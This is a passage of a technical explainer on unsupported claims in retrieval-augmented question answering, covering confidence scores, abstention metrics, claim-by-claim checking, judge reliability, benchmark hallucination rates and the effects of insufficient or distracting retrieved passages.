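# Unsupported answers in question answering from retrieved passages, and the use of confidence labels to reduce them

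## Answering from retrieved passages: support, correctness and confidence

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer with those passages as part of its input. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The method is attractive because an operator can update the collection without retraining the model, and a reader can check an answer against the retrieved passages.

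An answer based on retrieved passages can still contain unsupported claims, meaning claims that the passages neither state nor entail. Much of the literature calls these hallucinations. One family of remedies labels the answer with how well supported or how certain it should be, and uses the label to steer the model. Judging these remedies requires distinguishing whether the passages support an answer, whether the answer is correct, and how high it scores on some measure of confidence, because an answer can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

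### One question, from search to answer

A user might ask how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out. The retriever, or search component, converts the question into a vector, a long list of numbers. Lewis and colleagues split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and computed a vector for each chunk in advance. Their retriever ranks chunks by the inner product of the question's vector and the chunk's vector, and it was trained to make this product larger for passages that answer the question. The top few chunks, often five or ten, become the evidence. Suppose the best one gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and names his debut solo album as "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. This passage is an example from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021).

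The program joins the question and the retrieved passages into one input. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, supplies five Wikipedia passages with each question. Its prompt instructs the model to answer in a couple of words if it is confident and otherwise to write "I don't know".

The model produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question, the passages and whatever it has written so far. The program picks one token, often the most probable, appends it and repeats the step. For Harrison the first step might put 0.60 on "25", 0.20 on "26" and the rest elsewhere. With "25" in place, "years" and then "old" become very likely. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps, which Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting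 Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, write roughly as

P(answer | question, passages) = ∏ₖ P(tokenₖ | token₁ … tokenₖ₋₁, question, passages)

(One of the 2020 designs computed this product separately for each passage and then added up the results, weighted by the retriever's probability for each passage. Putting all the passages into one prompt is simpler.)

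The passages enter this formula only as a condition. Every factor also depends on the model's weights, which hold a great deal of information from training. A token can therefore be probable because a passage contains it or because the training data did, and the product doesn't show which. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Where no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. They counted this as a strength, since a system that can only copy from passages would score zero on those questions. Some of the answers may have been inferred from clues in the passages, so the share that came from memory alone may be lower than 11.8%. But the ability to give answers that aren't in the passages also allows a model to give wrong ones.

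### Support and correctness

Rashkin and colleagues propose testing support by putting "According to the passage" in front of a claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. A short answer must first be expanded into a full claim, so "25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' came out". This claim passes even though the passage never states Harrison's age, because a reader can calculate it from his birth date and the album's release date. People can apply the test by hand or approximate it with an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another.

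The test deliberately does not assess truth, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) calls a claim "faithful" if the passages entail it and "factually true" if established knowledge supports it, and stresses that a claim can be either one without the other. Examples of all four combinations are easy to produce from the Harrison passage, though a claim that is faithful but false requires a faulty copy of it.

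| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "He was 25." The two dates in the passage give the age. | "The album came out in November 1969." The copy of the passage has a misprinted year, and the answer repeats it. |
| Unsupported | "Harrison came from Liverpool." True, but the passage has no birthplace. | "Harrison came from Manchester." False, and also absent from the passage. |

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) divides unsupported claims into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one can't be confirmed or refuted from the source and may be true.

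Researchers disagree about whether the Liverpool answer is a fault. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that a true statement should not count as a hallucination merely because the passages lack it. That seems right for a trivia question but wrong for a tool that answers from a company's contracts, because a reader cannot tell an addition that happens to be true from an invented clause. It is sensible to measure support and correctness separately and decide how much each matters for the intended use.

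Supported but incorrect answers get less attention than they deserve. *FAITH* (2026) uses the term "misleading override" for cases where a misleading passage turned a model's right answer into a wrong one. Fadeeva and colleagues created such conditions by having GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible errors in dates, names and places. They then checked which scores still singled out a small Llama model's wrong answers, using a measure that is about 0 for a score no better than chance. AlignScore, a model that rates how well a text agrees with its source, came out at −0.03, compared with 0.23 in a milder test where unrelated passages replaced half of the originals. The probability that the Llama model gave the same answer without the passages reached 0.41 on the falsified set. How well a support check detects wrong answers depends on the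 accuracy of the passages, and when those are false, the model's memory can be the better guide.

An answer can also fail the person who asked without making any unsupported claims. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering on company documents, gives the example of a response that correctly notes some missing evidence but scores zero for correctness because it leaves an answerable question unanswered.

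### Where a confidence score comes from

A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct or supported. It can come from another model, such as AlignScore, or from the token probabilities of the model that wrote the answer. The answering model can also state its confidence as a percentage when prompted.

In an invented example, the model answers "25 years old" and assigns the three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.95 and 0.98. Their product is 0.56, and their mean, which Zhang and colleagues use, is 0.84. When asked for its confidence, the model writes 95%. An entailment model that is poor at subtracting dates returns 0.40. The answer is correct and supported, but its confidence ranges from 0.40 to 0.95 depending on the method.

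The numbers differ partly because they measure different things. An entailment score measures whether the passage supports the answer, not whether the answer is true. A token probability depends on the exact wording, so the probability of "25" can be lower because "twenty-five" would be equally good. A stated percentage is itself generated text, but it apparently reflects more than the token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that internal representations formed around the answer explain much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not.

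A model's stated confidence can be much higher than the confidence implied by its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small open models on ten-way multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style benchmark. Average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same items, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. On easier benchmarks the gap was small or went either way, so stated confidence is not always inflated.

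Even a single source of confidence can give different scores for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and measured its token probabilities after different preceding text, using five models and four datasets. The average score was 0.149 when the answer directly followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether stated confidence or token probability looked better calibrated. Neither of these two studies gave the models retrieved passages, so the figures may not carry over, but token probabilities can also be misleading when passages are supplied. Zhang and colleagues supplied them in a test on Natural Questions, and many of the wrong answers had a mean token probability above 0.8.

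### Labels that steer the answer

Confidence-conditioned generation means generating an answer given a label for how well supported or how certain it should be, so the model computes P(answer | question, passages, label). The label is often a control token, a special token that describes a property of the answer, such as "entailed by the evidence". The model learns from training examples which answers go with which token, and the operator then chooses the token for the property they want. A confidence token is a control token whose value is a confidence score sorted into one of a few ranges. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten such ranges in a prompt, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

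Plain words can serve as labels too. In *Analysis of Plan-based Retrieval for Grounded Text Generation*, Godbole, Monath and colleagues (2024) had a separate model answer a list of questions from search results. When that model had no confident answer to a question, they marked the question "unanswerable" in the final prompt, which reduced ungrounded text. The term "confidence label" thus covers several methods: tokens in the input, tokens in the output, models that grade their own answers, and training to abstain (decline to answer). In all of them, the label adds no evidence, so any effect must come from changing how the model uses the passages or how often it answers.

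### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Accuracy alone is not enough to describe a system that can abstain. For example, a hypothetical system might answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, answer 20 incorrectly and abstain on the other 40.

| Metric | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | answered ÷ all questions | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| Precision | correct ÷ answered | 40 ÷ 60 ≈ 67% |
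| Truthfulness | (correct + abstentions) ÷ all questions | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| Effective reliability | (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |

Truthfulness scores can mislead because a system that answers nothing scores 100%. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) notes that higher truthfulness often means lower helpfulness. In results from Zhang and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, given only a prompt to abstain when unsure, reached a truthfulness of 68.4% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents. Its precision was 38.8% and its effective reliability −11.6%. The model gave more wrong answers than right ones, but abstaining on nearly half the questions raised its truthfulness score.

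*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) introduced effective reliability for questions about images. The general form of the measure subtracts a penalty c for each wrong answer, and the table uses c = 1. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it raises the expected score only when p − c(1 − p) is above zero, or p > c/(1 + c). At c = 1 the threshold is one half. At c = 10 it is about 91%, and the invented system's score falls from 20% to −160%. Choosing c requires a judgement about how much harm a wrong answer does, which can't be determined from a benchmark.

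None of the four metrics shows whether the system abstained on the questions it would have got wrong. *I-CALM* (2026) tests this by forcing a best guess after every abstention. Suppose 10 of the invented system's 40 forced guesses are correct and 30 are wrong. Its answers to all 100 questions would then be 50 right and 50 wrong, so by abstaining it withheld 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The difference of 40 points measures how well it chose when to abstain. Random abstention would give a difference of about zero.

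Expected calibration error measures how well calibrated the confidence scores are, meaning how closely they match how often the answers are correct. To compute it, one sorts the answered questions into ranges by score, usually ten, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each range, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. If 30 of the system's answers had an average confidence of 0.90 and 24 were right, the gap is 0.10. If the other 30 averaged 0.60 and 16 were right, the gap is about 0.07, and the overall error is about 0.08. Lower is better, but a system that gave all 60 of these answers a score of 0.67 would have an error of almost zero, and its scores would be useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Kim and Kang therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a correct answer has a higher score than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for a constant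 score, the same as for guessing.

All of these numbers, as computed here, depend on comparing the system's answers with reference answers. Every figure in the table would stay the same if 10 of the invented system's 40 correct answers had come from the model's memory and nothing in the passages supported them.

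## How unsupported claims are detected and how common they are

Finding those 10 answers requires comparing each answer with its passages instead of with a reference answer. Because an answer often mixes supported and unsupported statements, many checking procedures break it into single factual statements, usually called atomic claims, and judge each one separately.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

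Suppose a model given the George Harrison passage answers: "Harrison was 25 when he released his first solo album, 'Wonderwall Music', which was the soundtrack to a film."

The first step is to split the answer. This sentence contains three claims:

1. George Harrison's first solo album was "Wonderwall Music".
2. George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out.
3. "Wonderwall Music" was the soundtrack to a film.

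Each claim repeats the names because the checker will read it without the rest of the answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of answers with citations, uses a language model to split answers into claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) uses fixed rules, which take little compute and give repeatable results but can leave two facts in one claim. For example, the rules produced the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the prison term but not the arrest date, and the checker gave the whole claim a support score of 0.00.

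Next, the checker looks for the evidence relevant to each claim. This step is unnecessary when the evidence is one short passage. In a long document, the checker may compare words or vectors to select a few relevant passages, and if it misses the right one, a supported claim will look unsupported.

An answer can be worded much like the retrieved passages and still make claims they do not support. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) scored answers largely by how closely their sentences resembled the passages. The answers came from *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection in which people marked the unsupported words. One GPT-4 answer, about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, got the highest possible score because its phrasing followed the passages closely, although the annotators had marked some of its content as unsupported.

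The third step is the judgement itself, by a person, an entailment model or a language model. Mulakkayala and colleagues prompt a Qwen model to say whether the source supports the claim, and calculate

P(support) = P("Yes") ÷ (P("Yes") + P("No"))

from the probabilities that the model gives to the two words. They treat a claim below 0.50 as unsupported. In the Harrison answer, a careful reader would accept the first two claims and reject the third, which is true but has no basis in the passage. The weak entailment model imagined earlier, which gave Harrison's age a score of 0.40, would reject the second claim too.

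Finally, the checker combines the verdicts. It can report the share of claims that are supported, or it can fail the whole answer for a single unsupported claim. Counted by claim, the Harrison answer has an error rate of 33% with the careful reader's verdicts and 67% with the weak entailment model's. Counted by answer, the error rate is 100%. It would be 0% if the checker tested only whether the claims were true.

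### How far the checkers can be trusted

Human judgement is the usual standard for detecting unsupported claims. Rashkin and colleagues call their standard "attributable to identified sources" and apply it with an "According to the passage" test. People check claims slowly and don't always agree. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check a little over 120 claims in answers to research questions, which took about ten hours because the students had to understand the cited papers first. The students agreed on whether the source supported the content for 92.5% of claims.

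Fan and colleagues compared three automatic checkers with the students' consensus. Their own judge, which reads the full text of sources, matched the consensus on 87.9% of claims. An OpenAI language model with web search matched it on 84.9%, and SAFE, an older method that reads only search engine snippets, on 81.8%. In a sample this small, the three-point gap between the top two is about four claims, so their order could easily change. All three checkers did better on the simpler question of whether the cited source existed and its details were right, with agreement of 94% or more.

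Percentage agreement can make a checker look better than it is when most of the material is supported. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested possible judges on 320 responses that people had already rated. About 79% of the responses were grounded, meaning that the supplied document supported everything in them that needed support, so a judge that approved every response would have been right about 79% of the time. The two judges that Cheng and colleagues selected, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, were right 76% and 72% of the time. Their choice still makes sense, because a judge that approves everything catches no ungrounded responses. They selected on a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses.

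| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded responses caught, out of 68 | 33 | 46 |
| Grounded responses wrongly failed, out of 252 | 42 | 69 |
| Share of failed responses that really were ungrounded | 44% | 40% |

Mulakkayala and colleagues found much the same with single claims. They compared their Qwen checker with the human marks in *RAGTruth* on 6,921 claims. The checker caught 86% of the claims that overlapped with words marked as unsupported, but only 40% of the claims it rejected had such an overlap. It rejected 37% of all claims, while only 17% overlapped with the human marks. It still rejected 30% when the threshold was lowered from 0.50 to 0.10. Some of the excess may come from imperfect matching between claims and marked words, and the sample consisted of answers that another detector had already flagged. Still, using this checker to estimate how common unsupported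 claims are would give about twice the human figure.

Different judges also give different rates for the same text. Mulakkayala and colleagues had three language models assess 916 answers. Human annotators found unsupported content in 81% of them, Llama in 91%, Qwen in 94% and Gemma in 99%. After an automatic edit meant to repair the answers, Qwen still found unsupported content in 65% and Gemma in 98%. All three models still ranked the original and edited versions in the same order. This agreement is some reason to trust a judge's comparison of two systems more than the rate it reports for either. Comparisons can also be biased, because language models tend to favour their own outputs, so Cheng and colleagues average the results from two judges made by different companies.

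Entailment models need less computation than language-model judges but are generally less accurate at detecting unsupported claims. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) compares both on the same sentences, along with the trained fact-checkers AlignScore and MiniCheck. It adds a simple alternative that measures how much less probable a sentence becomes when the passages are removed from the input. On RAGTruth, this method gave an unsupported sentence a more suspicious score than a supported one in 72 to 75% of random pairs, depending on the model that computed the probabilities. It did better than the entailment model but worse than a fact-checker that read all the passages together and a language-model judge. The judge needed about 47 times as much computation as the version of the method that used the least.

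Reading all the passages together matters because a claim can combine facts from two of them, and a checker given one passage at a time may find support in neither. Bouke's alternative works worst on short answers that the scoring model learned in training, because removing the passages then hardly changes their probability.

Researchers are trying to improve the judges. Vectara, a company that has run a public leaderboard of hallucination rates since 2023, built a judge that consults examples labelled by people (*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). Such labels are scarce, and in *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) know of only one public collection for retrieval-augmented generation, RAGTruth, in which people marked which words were unsupported.

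### Error rates when the text is supplied

*RAGTruth* contains nearly 18,000 responses from six models, which answered questions, summarized text and described structured data. Annotators labelled each unsupported passage as "conflict" or "baseless information" and noted whether the problem was evident or subtle. The two categories roughly match what Ji and colleagues call intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations.

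For the question-answering part, which uses search queries and retrieved passages, Shen counted any answer with at least one marked stretch as a failure. By this count, 29.6% of 5,767 answers failed. The rate was 4.4% for GPT-4, 8.1% for GPT-3.5, 32.4% for the largest Llama 2 model and 51.2% for the smallest. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are most useful as evidence that models given the same passages can differ more than tenfold in how often their answers go beyond those passages.

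FACTS Grounding, from Google, tests newer models on longer texts. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes the original version, in which each model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that needs a long answer. Each model is told to use only the document. The set has 1,719 examples, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), and half are kept private to prevent developers from tuning their models to the test. The requests avoid mathematics and expert knowledge. The test also involves no search, so failures can't be caused by a retriever missing the right passage.

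Two judges each decide whether everything in the response is grounded, and a single ungrounded claim fails the whole response. The benchmark then applies a second check to stop models from scoring well by saying very little. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" may be supported, but the judges fail it because it doesn't answer the question.

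In the results that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro at 69 to 70%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 only 36.2%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. The best model therefore failed on nearly a quarter of the requests, though the true failure rate may be lower because the judges tend to reject grounded responses. On the 320 human-rated responses, the two judges together would have given an average score of about 70%, compared with 79% from the human raters.

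### Error rates when the system does the searching

HalluHard covers the harder case where a model has to find its own sources. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. For the first three subjects, a judge takes up to five cited claims from each response, looks up their sources, and checks whether each reference is real and accurate and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For programming, the judge checks the whole response for invented packages, imports or functions.

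The table shows the percentage of failures with and without web search for the two models tested both ways. The GPT-5.2 figures are for the version that reasons before it answers.

| | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2, web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
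| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search helped a great deal on research and medicine. It did not help everywhere: GPT-5.2 had slightly more failures on law with search than without, and Claude had more on programming. (The average also mixes two units, since the programming column counts responses and the other three count claims.)

Most of the remaining failures were in the content rather than the references. On research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's bad references from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, but the source still failed to support the content in 51.6% of claims, down from 73.8%. Claude's content failures fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a claim cites the correct paper for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but says that it covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but SimpleQA's questions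 must have answers that do not change over time. A reader who only checked that the link worked would miss this error. Research papers were difficult partly because many are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results.

Commercial products that search a curated collection have similar problems. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three legal research tools with just over 200 queries: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They counted a response as a hallucination if it made a false statement about the law or cited a source that did not support its claim. They classed refusals, and responses that gave no valid source for their main points, as incomplete.

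In tests in 2024, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of queries, Westlaw's tool on about 33%, and GPT-4, without access to a legal database, on 43%. Retrieval therefore reduced errors, but the tools were still far from the "hallucination-free" citations that some legal vendors had advertised. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar rates, but the latter gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the queries, so more than four in ten of its remaining answers contained a hallucination. The products may have changed since these tests.

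### Why the rates can't be compared directly

These tests count different things, so comparing their results does not show whether unsupported claims have become more or less common.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Who judges | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, question answering | An answer with any content the passages don't support | People | 4.4–51.2% |
| FACTS Grounding | A response with any ungrounded claim, or one that doesn't address the request | Two language models | 23.8% for the leader in March 2026 |
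| HalluHard, web search | A claim with a bad reference or content its source doesn't support (whole responses for programming) | A language model | 30.2% and 38.2% |
| Legal research tools | A response with a false statement or a citation that doesn't support it | People | About 17–33% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search failed on 33.0% of legal claims in HalluHard, and Westlaw's tool failed on about 33% of queries. These rates aren't comparable, because an answer to one query can contain several claims. The similarity is especially misleading because most of HalluHard's legal questions come from the study by Magesh and colleagues, which tested Westlaw's tool. If 33% of claims failed independently and each answer contained five claims, about 86% of answers would have at least one failure. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share would be lower than 86%, but it would be at least 33% and probably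 far higher.

Bouke's sample from RAGTruth shows the same thing with human labels. Bouke chose 300 answers with unsupported content and 300 without, so the failure rate per answer was 50%. Of the 4,191 sentences in those answers, 534 (13%) contained unsupported content. Longer answers widen the gap between the rates per answer and per sentence, and a model can lower its rate per answer by writing less.

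Changing the judge can also change scores when the questions stay the same. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash led FACTS Grounding early in 2025 with 83.6%. The leading score a year later was lower, but Google had by then replaced the three original judges with two newer ones and revised their instructions. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, and the drop does not mean that models had become worse at using documents.

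Finally, some tests check whether the retrieved passages support a claim, and others check whether the claim is true. The remark about Harrison's film soundtrack would fail the first kind, such as RAGTruth, and pass the second. HalluHard also checks support, but against the source the model cites, which may contain text the model never saw. Without web search, the model may have no retrieved text at all, and the test then measures how well it remembers what a source contains.

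A model can answer more factual questions correctly than another but be worse at staying within a supplied document. Cheng and colleagues found this when they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model gave more correct answers both from memory (76.4% against 63.2%) and with a search tool (83.8% against 63.9%). But it scored lower on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stay within a supplied document (69.0% against 74.2%).

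## Why answers go beyond the evidence: missing, partial and conflicting passages

Some unsupported claims begin with the passages themselves. For the question about George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out, the retrieved passages could fall short in four ways:

| Problem | What the model might receive |
|---|---|
| Missing answer | Passages about Beatles recording sessions, with no birth date and no solo album |
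| Partial answer | The release date of "Wonderwall Music", but no birth date |
| On topic but irrelevant | A statement that Ringo Starr was 29 when his first solo album came out |
| Conflict | One passage that names "Wonderwall Music" (1968) as the first solo album and another that names "All Things Must Pass" (1970) |

Retrievers rank passages by relevance, and a very relevant passage can still lack the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error is and why it occurs closely matches the question but doesn't name a laboratory.

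### Sufficient and insufficient passages

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates errors caused by poor passages from errors that models make with good ones. It defines passages as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in them. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Unlike an entailment test, which needs an answer to check, this test needs only the question and the passages, so a system can apply it before the model writes anything. Like the "According to the passage" test, it doesn't assess truth.

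A reader may combine facts from several passages but may not fill in connections the passages leave out. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Contradictory passages are insufficient unless something in them shows which answer fits the question.

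People labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages by this definition, without using reference answers. Joren and colleagues then looked for a model that could do the same at scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels on 93.0% of pairs. An entailment model matched them on 82.6%, even though it had the reference answer. Searching the passages for the reference answer matched them on 80.9%.

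Gemini then labelled whether the passages were sufficient in three larger sets. FreshQA has questions about changing facts and comes with web pages chosen by people, which were sufficient for 77.4% of its 452 questions. MuSiQue and HotpotQA have questions that combine several facts, and the passages were sufficient for only about 45% of the 500 questions sampled from each. Raising the limit on extract length from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens hardly changed these shares.

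The table shows the percentage of correct answers with sufficient and insufficient passages.

| | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Sufficient passages helped every model, but even GPT-4o failed to answer 11% to 28% of questions correctly when it had them. Sometimes the model failed to combine facts that were all present. In other cases the passage disagreed with the reference answer, so an answer marked wrong may have been faithful to the passage.

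The larger models also gave many correct but unsupported answers when the passages were insufficient. Some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In others, the passages contained one fact and the rest came from the model's memory.

The remaining responses could be wrong answers or abstentions. Joren and colleagues give the full breakdown for the 115 human-labelled questions, of which 63 had sufficient passages and 52 did not.

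| | Sufficient: correct / abstained / wrong (%) | Insufficient: correct / abstained / wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

When the passages were sufficient, Claude answered 56 questions and got 54 right. When they were insufficient, it abstained more often but still answered 24 of 52 questions and got 5 right. GPT-4o answered 20 of the same 52 and got 12 right. The sample is too small to rank the models, and all of them are now old. But the results show that a model can abstain on about half of the questions it can't answer from the passages and still be wrong on most of the others.

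### Using sufficiency to decide when to answer

A system that abstains whenever the passages are insufficient loses the correct answers that models would have given anyway. Joren and colleagues instead used both sufficiency and the model's confidence in its own answer to decide when to abstain. They asked Gemini and GPT for their two most likely answers with a probability for each, and kept the more likely one. For Gemma, they sampled 20 answers per question and repeatedly asked the model whether an answer was right. FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini, labelled the passages as sufficient or insufficient.

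A logistic regression then used the two signals to predict whether the answer would be wrong. The system gives the answer only if its score is above a threshold, which the operator can raise for higher precision or lower for higher coverage. The method doesn't change the answering model, so it works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

Joren and colleagues compared this with a system that used confidence alone, at the same coverage. On HotpotQA, precision rose by more than 10% for Gemma at the strictest thresholds and by more than 5% for Gemini at around 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, precision did not improve for Gemma, because it was wrong so often that its confidence already captured everything the regression could use. The improvement comes from better choices about which answers to withhold, since the answers themselves stay the same.

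### Why more text can lead to more answers

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes abstention as roughly a threshold decision, in which a model is less likely to abstain the more confident it is. An irrelevant passage could raise confidence above the threshold without improving the answer. The passage about Ringo Starr mentions a Beatle, a first solo album and an age. Including it in the input makes the token "29" more probable and "I don't know" less probable.

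Joren and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for a drop in abstentions. When they added passages, Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini's from 100% to 18.6% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. They did not measure confidence directly, and some of the drop is desirable because the passages make more questions answerable. The prompt's wording may also have contributed. Their main prompt tells the model to use only the search results, and if a model gets that instruction without any search results, it should abstain.

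A test with a small Mistral model avoids part of this problem, because its prompts invited the model to answer "I don't know" both with and without passages. Adding passages cut abstentions on MuSiQue from 29.8% to 11.8%, and wrong answers fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, abstentions rose from 7.6% to 9.2%. The effect therefore depends on the model and the questions.

Rashtchian and Juan, who also worked on *Sufficient Context*, report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. However, the first figure covers all questions, while the second covers only those whose retrieved passages were insufficient, and those questions may be harder.

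Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, provide more direct evidence. They gave a model one irrelevant passage and told it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is

DE = 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE" | question, passage)

Amiraz and colleagues used an entailment model and a text search to remove passages that contained the answer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 72% of the distraction scores were either below 0.2 or above 0.8, so most passages had either little effect or a strong one. Largely the same passages were the most distracting across seven open models. A high score doesn't prove that the passage misled the model, because the model may have ignored the instruction and answered from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question.

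They also had Claude write four kinds of distracting passage. The mildest discussed a related topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question asked for Lincoln's own. The others described a hypothetical situation, denied a wrong answer or presented a wrong answer as uncertain. The uncertain statements had the strongest effect on average. One such passage said that many people wrongly believe the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in "Smokey and the Bandit II". A 3-billion-parameter Falcon model answered with that film, although another passage in the same prompt linked the song to the right one, "Honeysuckle Rose".

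On Natural Questions, adding one highly distracting passage to the correct passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points. Even for the largest model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. The correct passage contained sufficient evidence, so the distracting passage caused the entire loss.

Models also answer too readily when they are given no passages. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from clinical multiple-choice questions, and even the models that abstained most chose "insufficient information" in fewer than 40% of cases.

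### When passages contradict each other

If one passage puts a company's revenue at $10 million and another at $12 million, and nothing shows which is right, a system should point out the conflict or abstain. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models on cases like this. They took questions that leading models could answer and introduced flaws such as contradictions, ambiguity and missing facts. The models had to refuse to answer and name the right kind of flaw.

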